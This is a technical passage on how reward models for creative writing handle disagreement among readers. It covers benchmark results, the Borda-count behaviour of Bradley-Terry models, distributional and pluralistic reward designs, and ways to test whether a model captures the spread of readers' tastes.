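A correlation tends to fall when the range of scores becomes narrower, even if the model is just as accurate as before. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If *r* is the correlation for all responses, and a selection by human rating reduces the standard deviation of the ratings to a fraction *u* of its original size, the new correlation is approximately

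$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

To find responses of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their strictest filter leaves about 69 percent of the original standard deviation. A correlation of 0.50 would then fall to 0.37 without any change in how the model scores responses.

The average ratings of divisive responses also tend to fall in a narrower range, nearer the middle of the scale, because a response can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5. They are less precise, too. With 25 raters, the standard error is 0.1 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.3 if they have a standard deviation of 1.5. Some of the groups were also very small. The 2 percent of responses with the highest entropy are only 15 of the 750, too few for a reliable correlation. To show that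 disagreement itself causes the problem, researchers could compare divisive responses with uncontroversial ones whose averages cover the same range.

For the pairs, Jiang and colleagues used a different measure of disagreement:

$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of people who prefer each response, and $C_{\text{tie}}$ is the number who find them equally good. If 12 people prefer each response and one calls it a tie, the result is 0.5, the highest possible value. It is also 0.5 if all 25 call it a tie. The measure therefore can't distinguish two café slogans that everyone finds equally good from two goldfish poems that divide their readers evenly.

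Jiang and colleagues also tested only whether models matched the average rating, which they chose because it represents the raters' shared judgment. Suppose 25 people all give one story a 3, while 13 give another story a 1 and 12 give it a 5, so the averages are 3 and 2.92. A reward model that gave both stories nearly the same score would do very well on this test, but its scores wouldn't show that nearly half the readers loved the second story.

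### How well do reward models predict preferences in creative writing?

Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether models can pick the text that people preferred. They give very different impressions of how well models do, partly because the preferences come from different people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes on human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, in which a model has to find the best of four stories. WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness*, uses the scores of 11 trained evaluators.

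| Benchmark | Source of the preferences | Guessing | AI judges without special training | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | trained evaluators | 50% | 53.9% on average | 52.7% on average for models that only output a score; 81.8% for the best model that reasons first (English) |
| LitBench | Reddit upvotes | 50% | 73% for the best | 78% after training on similar stories |
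| StoryRMB | mostly votes by four AI models, which people then checked | 25% | 66.3% for the best | 49.7% for the best existing one; 75.0% after training on stories |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that ordinary reward models learn to detect errors but not literary quality, because they do little better than guessing once an automated filter has removed texts with objective faults. The four models' average accuracy of 52.7 percent is weak evidence for this. One model scored 62.6 percent on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be luck. Another was a reward model for mathematics. Its English results are identical to a third model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

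The paper also argues that reward models need to reason in words before they choose. Its best model did this and reached 81.8 percent in English, but two others that did so reached only 56.8 and 62.5 percent. When Fein and colleagues trained reward models to write out their reasoning, accuracy fell to 72 percent. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7 percent, apparently on LitBench, for a model that first works out criteria for each request. Written reasoning may help in some designs, but these results don't show that it helps in general.

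The models' accuracy also varied greatly by genre. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 AI judges in *Beyond Correctness* scored below 50 percent, and three scored just 17.4 percent. Guessing would have got about half right, so those three consistently preferred the scripts that the evaluators had marked lower. On English poems, all 14 scored 50 percent or more. However, the percentages imply only about 23 pairs of scripts and 25 pairs of poems. Since every judge saw the same pairs, a few unusual scripts could have lowered nearly all of their scores.

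On StoryRMB, models were generally better at recognising fluent stories than creative ones or those with strong characters. GPT-4o, the best of the existing models, chose the preferred story 73.3 percent of the time when the main difference was fluency and 63.7 percent when it was creativity. Several reward models did worse than random guessing, and one chose the preferred story only 14.9 percent of the time. Existing models did especially badly when the preferred story was by a human and the three alternatives were by AI. Using such models in training would push a model's stories further from human ones.

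However, Xia and colleagues used AI models for much of the labelling, which may give other AI judges an advantage. Four models ranked the AI-written stories, and people checked the rankings. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed.

WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench leave out many of the cases where taste matters most. The evaluators for WritingPreferenceBench had eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements over 50 examples. The researchers then kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reused 263 of these pairs and excluded ties. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues removed pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25 percent. These filters make it more certain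 which text readers prefer, but they also remove pairs that divide readers, so high accuracy on these benchmarks wouldn't show that a reward model recognises disagreement.

In another test, Fein and colleagues had their reward model pick the best and worst of 64 AI-generated stories for each of 40 prompts. Between 10 and 13 people then compared each pair. They preferred the model's top choice 57 percent of the time and its bottom choice 41 percent of the time. The 57 percent is well below the earlier 78 percent, even though these stories were at opposite ends of the model's ranking. One reason may be that the model had learned from human stories and was now judging AI ones. The two figures also measure different things, because upvotes combine the opinions of many readers, while this test counted each person's choice. If readers split 60 to 40 over every pair, even a perfect reward model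 would match only 60 percent of their choices.

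## How could a reward model represent disagreement instead of averaging it?

A reward model that returns one number has to combine readers' conflicting preferences into a single score. The standard training method does this with a voting rule that developers rarely choose on purpose. Other designs preserve the disagreement, but readers benefit only if developers also change how the writing model uses that information.

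### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters' choices depend on something the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. They call this hidden context. They proved that if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model with enough data ranks the responses by Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. A response's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the other *m* − 1 responses:

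$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Suppose a story has three possible endings. Of 100 readers, 60 like A best, then B, then C. The other 40 like B best, then C, then A. The table shows how often each ending wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

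Most readers like A best, and it beats both other endings head to head. But B has the higher average win rate because it wins every comparison with C, which nobody likes best. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model would predict that 58 percent of readers prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do.

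B is a defensible winner because nobody likes it least, while 40 readers like A least. But the result depends on which responses raters happen to compare. If more than half of the comparisons were between A and B, and the rest were split evenly between the other two pairs, A would get the highest score. Raters can also influence the result by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 21 of the 60 readers who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 59.5 percent and A would win. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning and voting theory, An and Du (2026) note that preference training applies such a rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

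Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about grants for poor students. The few who need a grant care a great deal, but their choices count the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. No training method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. The learned ranking matches the average benefit if individual benefits vary around the average in the same way for every response. That is unlikely for poems, because some divide their readers much more than others.

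Combining raters' choices differently can reduce the damage. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. This ratio is at least about twice as high for RLHF and DPO as for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose responses no other model's would beat on average. When training also limits how far the model can move from the reference model, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can be unlimited, depending on which pairs of responses raters compared. In the example of the three endings, though, Nash learning would still give everybody ending A, including the 40 readers who like it least.

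### Recording the spread of scores

Researchers have proposed several designs that record disagreement, and they differ in the data they need:

| Design | Learns from | Returns for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | comparisons, sometimes with ties and strength of preference | an average score and a measure of spread |
| Score categories | comparisons or ratings | a probability for each possible score |
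| Set of reward functions | the share of raters who preferred each response | several scores, each with a weight |
| Taste space | comparisons labelled by rater | a score for each position in the space |
| Personal reward models | many comparisons by one person | that person's score |

The first two are both distributional reward models, which return a range of scores with probabilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version of each. In the simpler one, the reward model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every response, as if readers' scores followed a bell curve. The probability that a reader prefers A to B is then

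$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If poem A's mean is 0.5 higher than poem B's and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, 76 percent of readers should prefer A. If both have a standard deviation of 2, only 57 percent should.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the spread reflects real disagreement by using data in which some raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't told which instruction applied. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. The share was 89 percent when they trained the model on the helpfulness choices alone, 77 percent on the harmlessness choices alone, and 53 percent on both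 together. The lower share for the combined data indicates that the method detected the conflict, though two opposing instructions are a much more obvious difference than two tastes in poetry.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested similar models on ordinary disagreements between raters. Their mean-and-variance model also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, and it accounted for a rater's tendency to give similar responses similar scores. They measured how well each model could tell pairs that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's choice instead of the majority's. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, which is better but would still mean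 misjudging many pairs. It was no less accurate at predicting which response raters preferred.

A measure of spread doesn't show why people disagree. In the same two datasets, raters disagreed on 39 and 24 percent of pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of these pairs and labelled the causes, often more than one per pair. Aesthetic taste contributed to 14 percent of disagreements in one dataset and 22 percent in the other. One such pair was two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Length contributed to 38 and 44 percent, unclear requests to 20 and 22 percent, and mistakes in the responses to 14 and 24 percent. A high variance might therefore mean that readers disagree about a poem or that some raters overlooked an error. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the scale of the variance is also arbitrary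 if the model learns only from comparisons, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged.

A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the readers give a poem 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the fitted curve peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. A model that returns a separate probability for each score can represent both groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on ratings from 1 to 5 and measured how divisive a response was by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 for the divided poem and 0 for a poem that everyone rates 3. This model recognised divisive pairs better than the mean-and-variance model, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.58 on the same dataset.

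But even a perfect distribution of ratings for each poem doesn't show whether the same readers like both. Suppose two poems each get a 1 from half the readers and a 5 from the other half. A chatbot that can write both could please everyone if different halves love them, but if the same half loves both, the other half needs a third poem. The distributions are identical in both cases, so a developer can't learn from the reward model which kind of variety is missing.

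### A set of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, make this connection by replacing the single reward function with a small set. Each function scores every response, so it has consistent tastes of its own, and each has a weight α. The set's prediction for a pair is the total weight of the functions that prefer A:

$$\hat{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big]$$

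The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The set is pairwise calibrated if this total matches the share of people who prefer A, which the researchers write *p\**. They measure the error as the average squared difference over requests and pairs of responses, and call a set ε-calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Two reward functions are enough to reproduce all three preference shares for the endings. One ranks the endings A, B, C with a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4. Together they give 60, 60 and 100 percent, which no single Bradley-Terry score could do.

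A set doesn't need one function for every reader. If you pick *k* people at random and give their reward functions equal weight, the share of them who prefer A differs from the true share only by sampling error, with a variance of *p\**(1 − *p\**)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Some set of about 1/(4ε) functions must therefore be ε-calibrated. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, however many people there are. This argument proves only that such a set exists. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single request and with the exact shares known.

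The method adds reward models to the set one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of raters who preferred each response, instead of the majority's choice. Each later model learns to predict the difference between the actual share and the set's current prediction, and all the weights are readjusted after it is added. The method doesn't require data on who made which choice, but it does require several raters for every pair.

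They tested this on four datasets, three with human raters and one with other reward models as raters. On new requests, sets of two to four reward models matched the split among raters more closely than any single model that always picks one response outright. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

That is an easy baseline to beat. If raters split 60 to 40, a model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict 60 percent and have no error on that pair. The comparison doesn't show whether a set of reward models also beats a single model trained to predict the share of raters who prefer each option. The example of the three endings shows that a set can do better in principle, but not how often real readers' tastes have this structure.

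The tastes in the set may also not match those of any real group. Suppose half of all readers rank three endings A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and nobody likes B best. The pairs would also split 50 to 50 if readers were spread evenly over all six possible rankings, but a third of them would like B best. A calibrated set could represent either population. A developer who used it to decide which endings to write might leave out B and never learn that a third of readers liked it best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between two responses can't distinguish these populations, and suggest asking people to rank several responses or pick the best of a larger group.

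They also worry that a set might include an extreme reward function that most people would reject. They prove that developers can remove such outliers with limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak where tastes differ widely. If the best single reward function contradicts 30 percent of people's choices and the set's typical error is 10 points, a function must contradict at least 90 percent of choices to qualify as an outlier under the theorem. A developer might also want to keep some unusual tastes in fiction, since an eccentric story harms nobody.

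### Reader types, taste spaces and personal models

If the data records who made each choice, a reward model can learn about readers as well as texts. The simplest approach is to divide readers into types and train a reward model for each. Marco and colleagues found one cluster of mostly expert readers and another of mostly general readers, but the literature students in their data were spread across both. This suggests that taste may vary gradually with experience. Halpern and colleagues object that people with the same background still disagree sharply, and that small groups may provide too little data to train on.

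A taste space allows for readers who fall between types. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, adapted an idea from psychology in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Their model learns a few prototype points, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and describes reader *i* as a weighted mixture of them:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

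In one version, the chance that this reader prefers A rises with the reader's squared distance to B minus their squared distance to A. For example, a space for wedding toasts might have one axis for jokes and one for sentiment, with prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A reader who is 70 percent the first type and 30 percent the second is at (0.7, 0.3). The squared distance is 0.05 to a funny toast at (0.9, 0.2) and 0.61 to a tearful one at (0.2, 0.9). Applying the logistic function to the difference, 0.56, gives a 64 percent chance that the reader prefers the funny toast. A real model learns the axes from data, and they may not be as easy to name.

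The advantage is that a new reader needs only a few weights, because the space and the prototypes come from everyone else. But in simulations, the model sometimes did worse than a single shared reward function when it had too few choices from each reader, and adding prototypes increased the number of choices it needed from each new reader. A single ideal point can also misrepresent someone with two separate tastes. A reader who loves both slapstick and elegies might end up halfway between them, next to gently humorous stories they find dull.

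The results depended on the data. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images and simulated two groups who liked different colours, their model predicted 95.2 percent of choices, compared with 75.4 percent for a model that assumed a single shared taste. On real human judgments of summaries, accuracy barely improved, from 59.3 percent with one prototype to 59.7 percent with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that this data had little disagreement for the model to learn. The raters had followed a strict rubric, and the people who collected the data had kept only raters who agreed with them often enough. A developer who wants to model taste would therefore need to change how raters work before changing the reward model.

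A personal reward model goes further and learns each reader's taste separately. Chung and colleagues trained such models for their 60 readers and reached about 70 percent accuracy with only 15 choices from a reader. However, they again reported the best of several test scores on very few pairs, so this doesn't show that 15 choices are enough. Their simpler models, such as logistic regression, are better evidence for stable personal taste because the researchers didn't pick the best score for them. These models predicted readers' choices more accurately than general-purpose language models, which were right only 55 to 56 percent of the time after seeing five of a reader's choices.

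Chung and colleagues asked readers about their favourite genres, their reasons for reading and the qualities they valued in a text. Adding these answers to the model didn't reliably make it more accurate than using one reader's choices alone. The survey and 100 comparisons took each reader between two and five hours, and few chatbot users would spend that long setting up a story generator.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) turns a person's past choices into a written profile to guide a language model. In Chung and colleagues' test, the method did almost as well as logistic regression and clearly better than showing the language model a few examples. But its accuracy hardly changed as the number of choices rose from 15 to 90, so the profiles may leave out much of what the extra choices reveal.

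### Using the record of disagreement

None of these designs changes the stories if the writing model still maximises an average. A mean-and-variance reward model would have no effect if training used only the mean. Averaging a set of reward functions also reduces it to a single score. In the example of the three endings, suppose each function gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the averages are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. These averages reproduce the Borda ranking, and the KL-penalised objective would then magnify B's lead.

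The next table shows what the 100 readers would get under different rules, if the developer knew their tastes perfectly:

| What the writing model does | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes B, which has the highest average | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Always writes A, which wins every comparison | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Writes A 60% of the time and B 40% | 52% | 24% | 24% |
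| Writes A a third of the time and B two thirds | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| Writes each reader's favourite | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Before choosing among these rules, a developer could keep training from favoring one side of a disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately. This takes little effort, but it can't bring back endings that SFT has already made rare.

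Another option is to avoid responses that anyone might strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response at the level that only 1 percent of its predicted scores fall below. They tested this on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. With the cautious score, a model that predicted score categories did so 13 percent of the time, and it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness on harmless requests. This is a sensible use of disagreement for safety, but applied to poems it would penalise those that some readers love and others hate, and favour ones that everybody finds acceptable.

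### Sampling in proportion to taste

A writing model could keep divisive stories by choosing a reward function at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight, and writing the story that function scores highest. Halpern and colleagues recommend this especially for creative work, because it preserves variety across many requests. In the example, 60 percent of the stories would end with A and 40 percent with B.

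The main objection to sampling is that only 52 percent of readers would get their favourite ending, compared with 60 percent if the model always wrote A, and 24 percent would get the one they like least. A bad match does little harm to a reader who can ask for another story, but more to someone who needs a single toast by this evening. Sampling also suits only disagreements about taste, because a model shouldn't repeat a factual error in a tenth of its answers just because a tenth of raters missed it.

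### One writing model for each reward function

Halpern and colleagues would train a separate writing model on each reward function. A chatbot could then show the user one response from each model or combine them into a single answer. Showing several responses suits brainstorming, where a café owner would be glad to see six slogans. It suits long stories less well, because the user would have to read all six. Combining the responses risks averaging the tastes again, and it is hard to see how a story could end with both a reunion and a parting.

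Training and running several models also costs more, and each of them might still be repetitive. If preference training narrows each model to one kind of story, six models may produce only six kinds, or fewer if their reward functions are too similar. To approximate the separate models, Halpern and colleagues took 100 responses from one model and selected the one that each reward function scored highest. When they asked for the most difficult sport to play, two of the five functions they showed gave the same answer the highest score. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the highest-scoring responses were all cautious and differed mainly in tone, length and emphasis. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, so they may not be typical, and none asked for fiction.

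### Protecting the worst-served group

Instead of raising average satisfaction, a developer can try to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off. Halpern and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, who trained a reward function for each group of raters and then optimised the writing model for the group with the lowest reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

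Suppose each reader's first, second and last choices score 2, 1 and 0 points. The best solution for the three endings is then for the model to write ending A one third of the time and ending B two thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average of about 1.33 points. If the model always wrote B, the group that prefers A would get only 1 point, and if it always wrote A, the other group would get none.

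The rule ignores how large the groups are. The answer would be the same if 99 readers ranked the endings A, B, C and one ranked them B, C, A. A few hard-to-please readers could therefore determine what everyone else reads. The rule also has to compare satisfaction between groups, but a score of 1.33 may mean mild approval from one group and delight from another, and comparisons between texts can't reveal the difference. Finally, the result depends on how the developer draws the groups, because the rule doesn't protect a reader whose taste is unusual within their own group.

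### Letting the user choose

Each reader in the example would get their favourite ending if they could choose it, or if the chatbot had a personal reward model that predicted it. This is the most attractive solution for a specific request, since readers who want different endings no longer have to compromise.

Users may not know which reward function to choose. Reward functions learned without raters' identities come without labels, so somebody would have to work out which one gives sentimental toasts high scores and describe it to users. Users might also find it hard to say what they like, as Chung and colleagues' results suggest. Many would probably leave the default setting alone, so it would determine what most people read.

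A personal model avoids the need to choose, but it can narrow what each person reads even as it increases variety across people. Ten readers with ten personal models might receive ten kinds of story between them, yet each would keep getting the same kind. Preference training can magnify one person's leanings just as it magnifies a majority's. Suppose a reader picks the sad story over the funny one 70 percent of the time, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β = 0.1, the best solution to the RLHF objective would give that reader a sad story more than 99.9 percent of the time.

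Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models could create "echo chambers", and they prefer a small set of shared reward functions partly for this reason. They did not measure the effect. A test would have to follow the same readers over many stories and record both how well each story suited them and how much the stories varied. A personal model could sample from several reward functions for the same reader, but it would first have to learn how that reader's taste changes with mood or occasion, which a single personal score doesn't record.

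## How could anyone check that a reward model represents disagreement?

A reward model can correctly predict that readers will split evenly over two poems without showing whether they have opposite tastes or no preference. To find out which, researchers need data that most preference datasets lack, especially several judgments by the same reader.

### Two ways to split evenly

Suppose two groups of 100 readers choose between two poems about goldfish, A and B. In the first group, nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. In the second, 50 readers always prefer A and 50 always prefer B. If each reader chooses once, both groups split about 50 to 50, and adding a million readers to each wouldn't help tell them apart. The difference matters because a chatbot could give the indifferent readers either poem, but it would need both poems to satisfy everyone in the divided group.

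Asking every reader twice separates the populations. Indifferent readers repeat their choice 50 percent of the time, and divided readers repeat it 100 percent of the time. If reader *i* picks A with probability $p_i$, then on average

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between two readers} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

Two different readers agree half the time in both populations, but the variance of taste is 0 among the indifferent readers and 0.25, the maximum, among the divided ones.

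Real readers probably fall in between. If the vote is even and self-agreement is 70 percent, perhaps 40 percent of readers have firm, opposing tastes and the rest pick at random. Or perhaps each reader has a favourite and picks it 82 percent of the time. Two choices per reader can't distinguish these cases, and in this example three can't either. With four choices, about 48 percent of readers would give the same answer every time in the first case and about 44 percent in the second.

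Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers should check whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no stable opinion. Removing highly inconsistent raters from existing data changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This result concerns harm rather than taste, but a rater can just as easily lack an opinion about a poem.

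Self-agreement can also mislead. A reader who always clicks on the left-hand poem seems consistent unless the poems swap places, and one who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that repetition can't reveal a difference in interpretation, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent too.

Repeated choices can even change which poem ranks higher. Suppose 60 percent of readers score A two points above B on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 40 percent score B four points above A. B's average score is 0.4 points higher, but A wins about 54 percent of single comparisons. The second group's preference is twice as strong, but they pick their favourite only slightly more reliably (98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent).

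In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) proved that a modest number of repeated comparisons can recover the ranking by average score. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method, which estimates each person's preference and averages the results, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ² because its estimates are biased. The proof assumes that repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful for readers who remember the story. Existing data also has too few choices per person. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user.

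### A spread without a scale

When a reward model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, the value of σ alone doesn't measure disagreement, because comparisons don't fix its scale. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the model's predictions unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2 give poem A a 76 percent chance of being preferred, and so do means of 0.5 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5.

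Even relative spreads can be hard to recover. If two poems have the same mean, the formula predicts an even split whatever their spreads, so comparing them can't show that one is divisive. With *m* responses to a request, there are 2*m* − 2 unknown means and spreads once the zero point and scale are fixed, but only *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. There are fewer pairs than unknowns unless a request has at least four responses, and most preference datasets have two.

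Fang and colleagues address the problem with anchor labels, which record whether a response clears a fixed threshold. If a share $q_1$ of readers place a poem above the threshold $\tau_1$ and a share $q_2$ place it above a higher threshold $\tau_2$, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1, \qquad z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$$

Here is an invented example with thresholds at 0 and 1:

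| | Readers who find it worth reading | Readers who find it excellent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poem B | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The labels show that poem B divides readers much more than poem A, although a direct comparison would end in a tie. Two anchors are enough only if readers' scores follow a bell curve. That assumption can't be tested with two anchors, because some bell curve fits any two such percentages, but a third anchor could show that it is wrong.

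In simulations with known answers, Fang and colleagues' model recovered the means and the spreads. But for real responses, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from one of two DeepSeek models. A spread learned from a single judge's labels reflects how hard those labels are to predict from the text, not how much readers disagree.

For models trained on the MultiPref dataset, adding the anchors raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73.2 percent to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. But the benchmark tests whether a model picks the better response, so the gain could come from information about quality from the extra judge. To test the method on taste, researchers would need to collect the anchor labels from readers.

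### Predicting the vote on new pairs

With suitable data, researchers can compare a reward model's predictions with readers' votes on new pairs, then with the full range of scores readers give, and then with the choices of readers who were not in its training data. The most demanding test is whether a writing model trained with the reward model produces stories that reflect readers' disagreement.

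For votes, the natural measure is the squared error between predicted and actual shares, as in pairwise calibration. Halpern and colleagues point out that a limited number of raters biases it. If the true share is $p^*$ and *n* people vote, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p_{\text{observed}})^2\big]=(\hat p-p^*)^2+\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}$$

The last term is sampling error, which remains even if the model is perfect. For an evenly divided pair with five raters, it is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 22 percentage points. With 25 raters, the typical error is 10 points. Researchers can estimate this term as $p_{\text{observed}}(1-p_{\text{observed}})/(n-1)$ and subtract it. They should also compare the result with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares.

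Predicting votes is the weakest of these tests because a forecast of an even split is correct whether readers are indifferent or divided. Asking how strongly raters prefer one option helps a little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as divisive only if raters chose opposite sides, and they excluded pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. This removes some indifferent raters, but not those who click "strongly prefer" at random.

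### Predicting the range of scores

A stricter test compares the predicted distribution of scores, *P*, with the distribution *Q* that readers actually gave. Three common measures are

$$L_1=\sum_s |P(s)-Q(s)|, \qquad W=\sum_s |F_P(s)-F_Q(s)|, \qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M)$$

where $F$ is the share of scores at or below *s* and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. All three are 0 for a perfect prediction.

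Suppose half the readers give a poem 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5:

| Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 3 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Half give it 2, half give it 4 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Equal shares for every score | 0.8 | 0.27 | 1.2 |

Only the Wasserstein distance gives any credit for predicting two camps in nearly the right places. The vaguest prediction scores best on all three measures, so a reward model that predicts a wide spread for everything could score well on divisive poems. A fair test therefore needs a baseline that makes the same prediction for every text.

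In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their reward model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until they become plausible scores for a given response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, whose distribution can have any number of peaks. On ordinary benchmarks, the model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data, so representing a distribution didn't reduce accuracy.

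The researchers compared its predictions with repeated human ratings from 0 to 4 in the dataset HelpSteer2. Lower numbers are better:

| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein / JS / L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein / JS / L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 / 0.215 / 0.907 | 0.846 / 0.251 / 1.006 |
| Overall distribution of ratings, the same for every response | 1.030 / 0.231 / 1.012 | 1.019 / 0.224 / 0.994 |
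| One bell curve for every response | 1.032 / 0.254 / 1.054 | 1.024 / 0.252 / 1.052 |
| A single score for each response | 1.032 / 0.254 / 1.407 | 0.995 / 0.415 / 1.386 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model did best on every measure. For correctness, it had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the overall distribution of ratings, which ignores the response, did better on the other two measures. The results support the modest claim that the model learned something about how ratings vary between responses.

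The baselines give a poor result to compare against, but no estimate of the best possible one. If true opinion were spread evenly over the five scores, even a perfect prediction would have an average Wasserstein distance from the observed ratings of about 0.59 with five ratings per response, or 0.28 with 25. Without such a limit for the actual data, it's hard to judge whether 0.804 is close to the best possible result.

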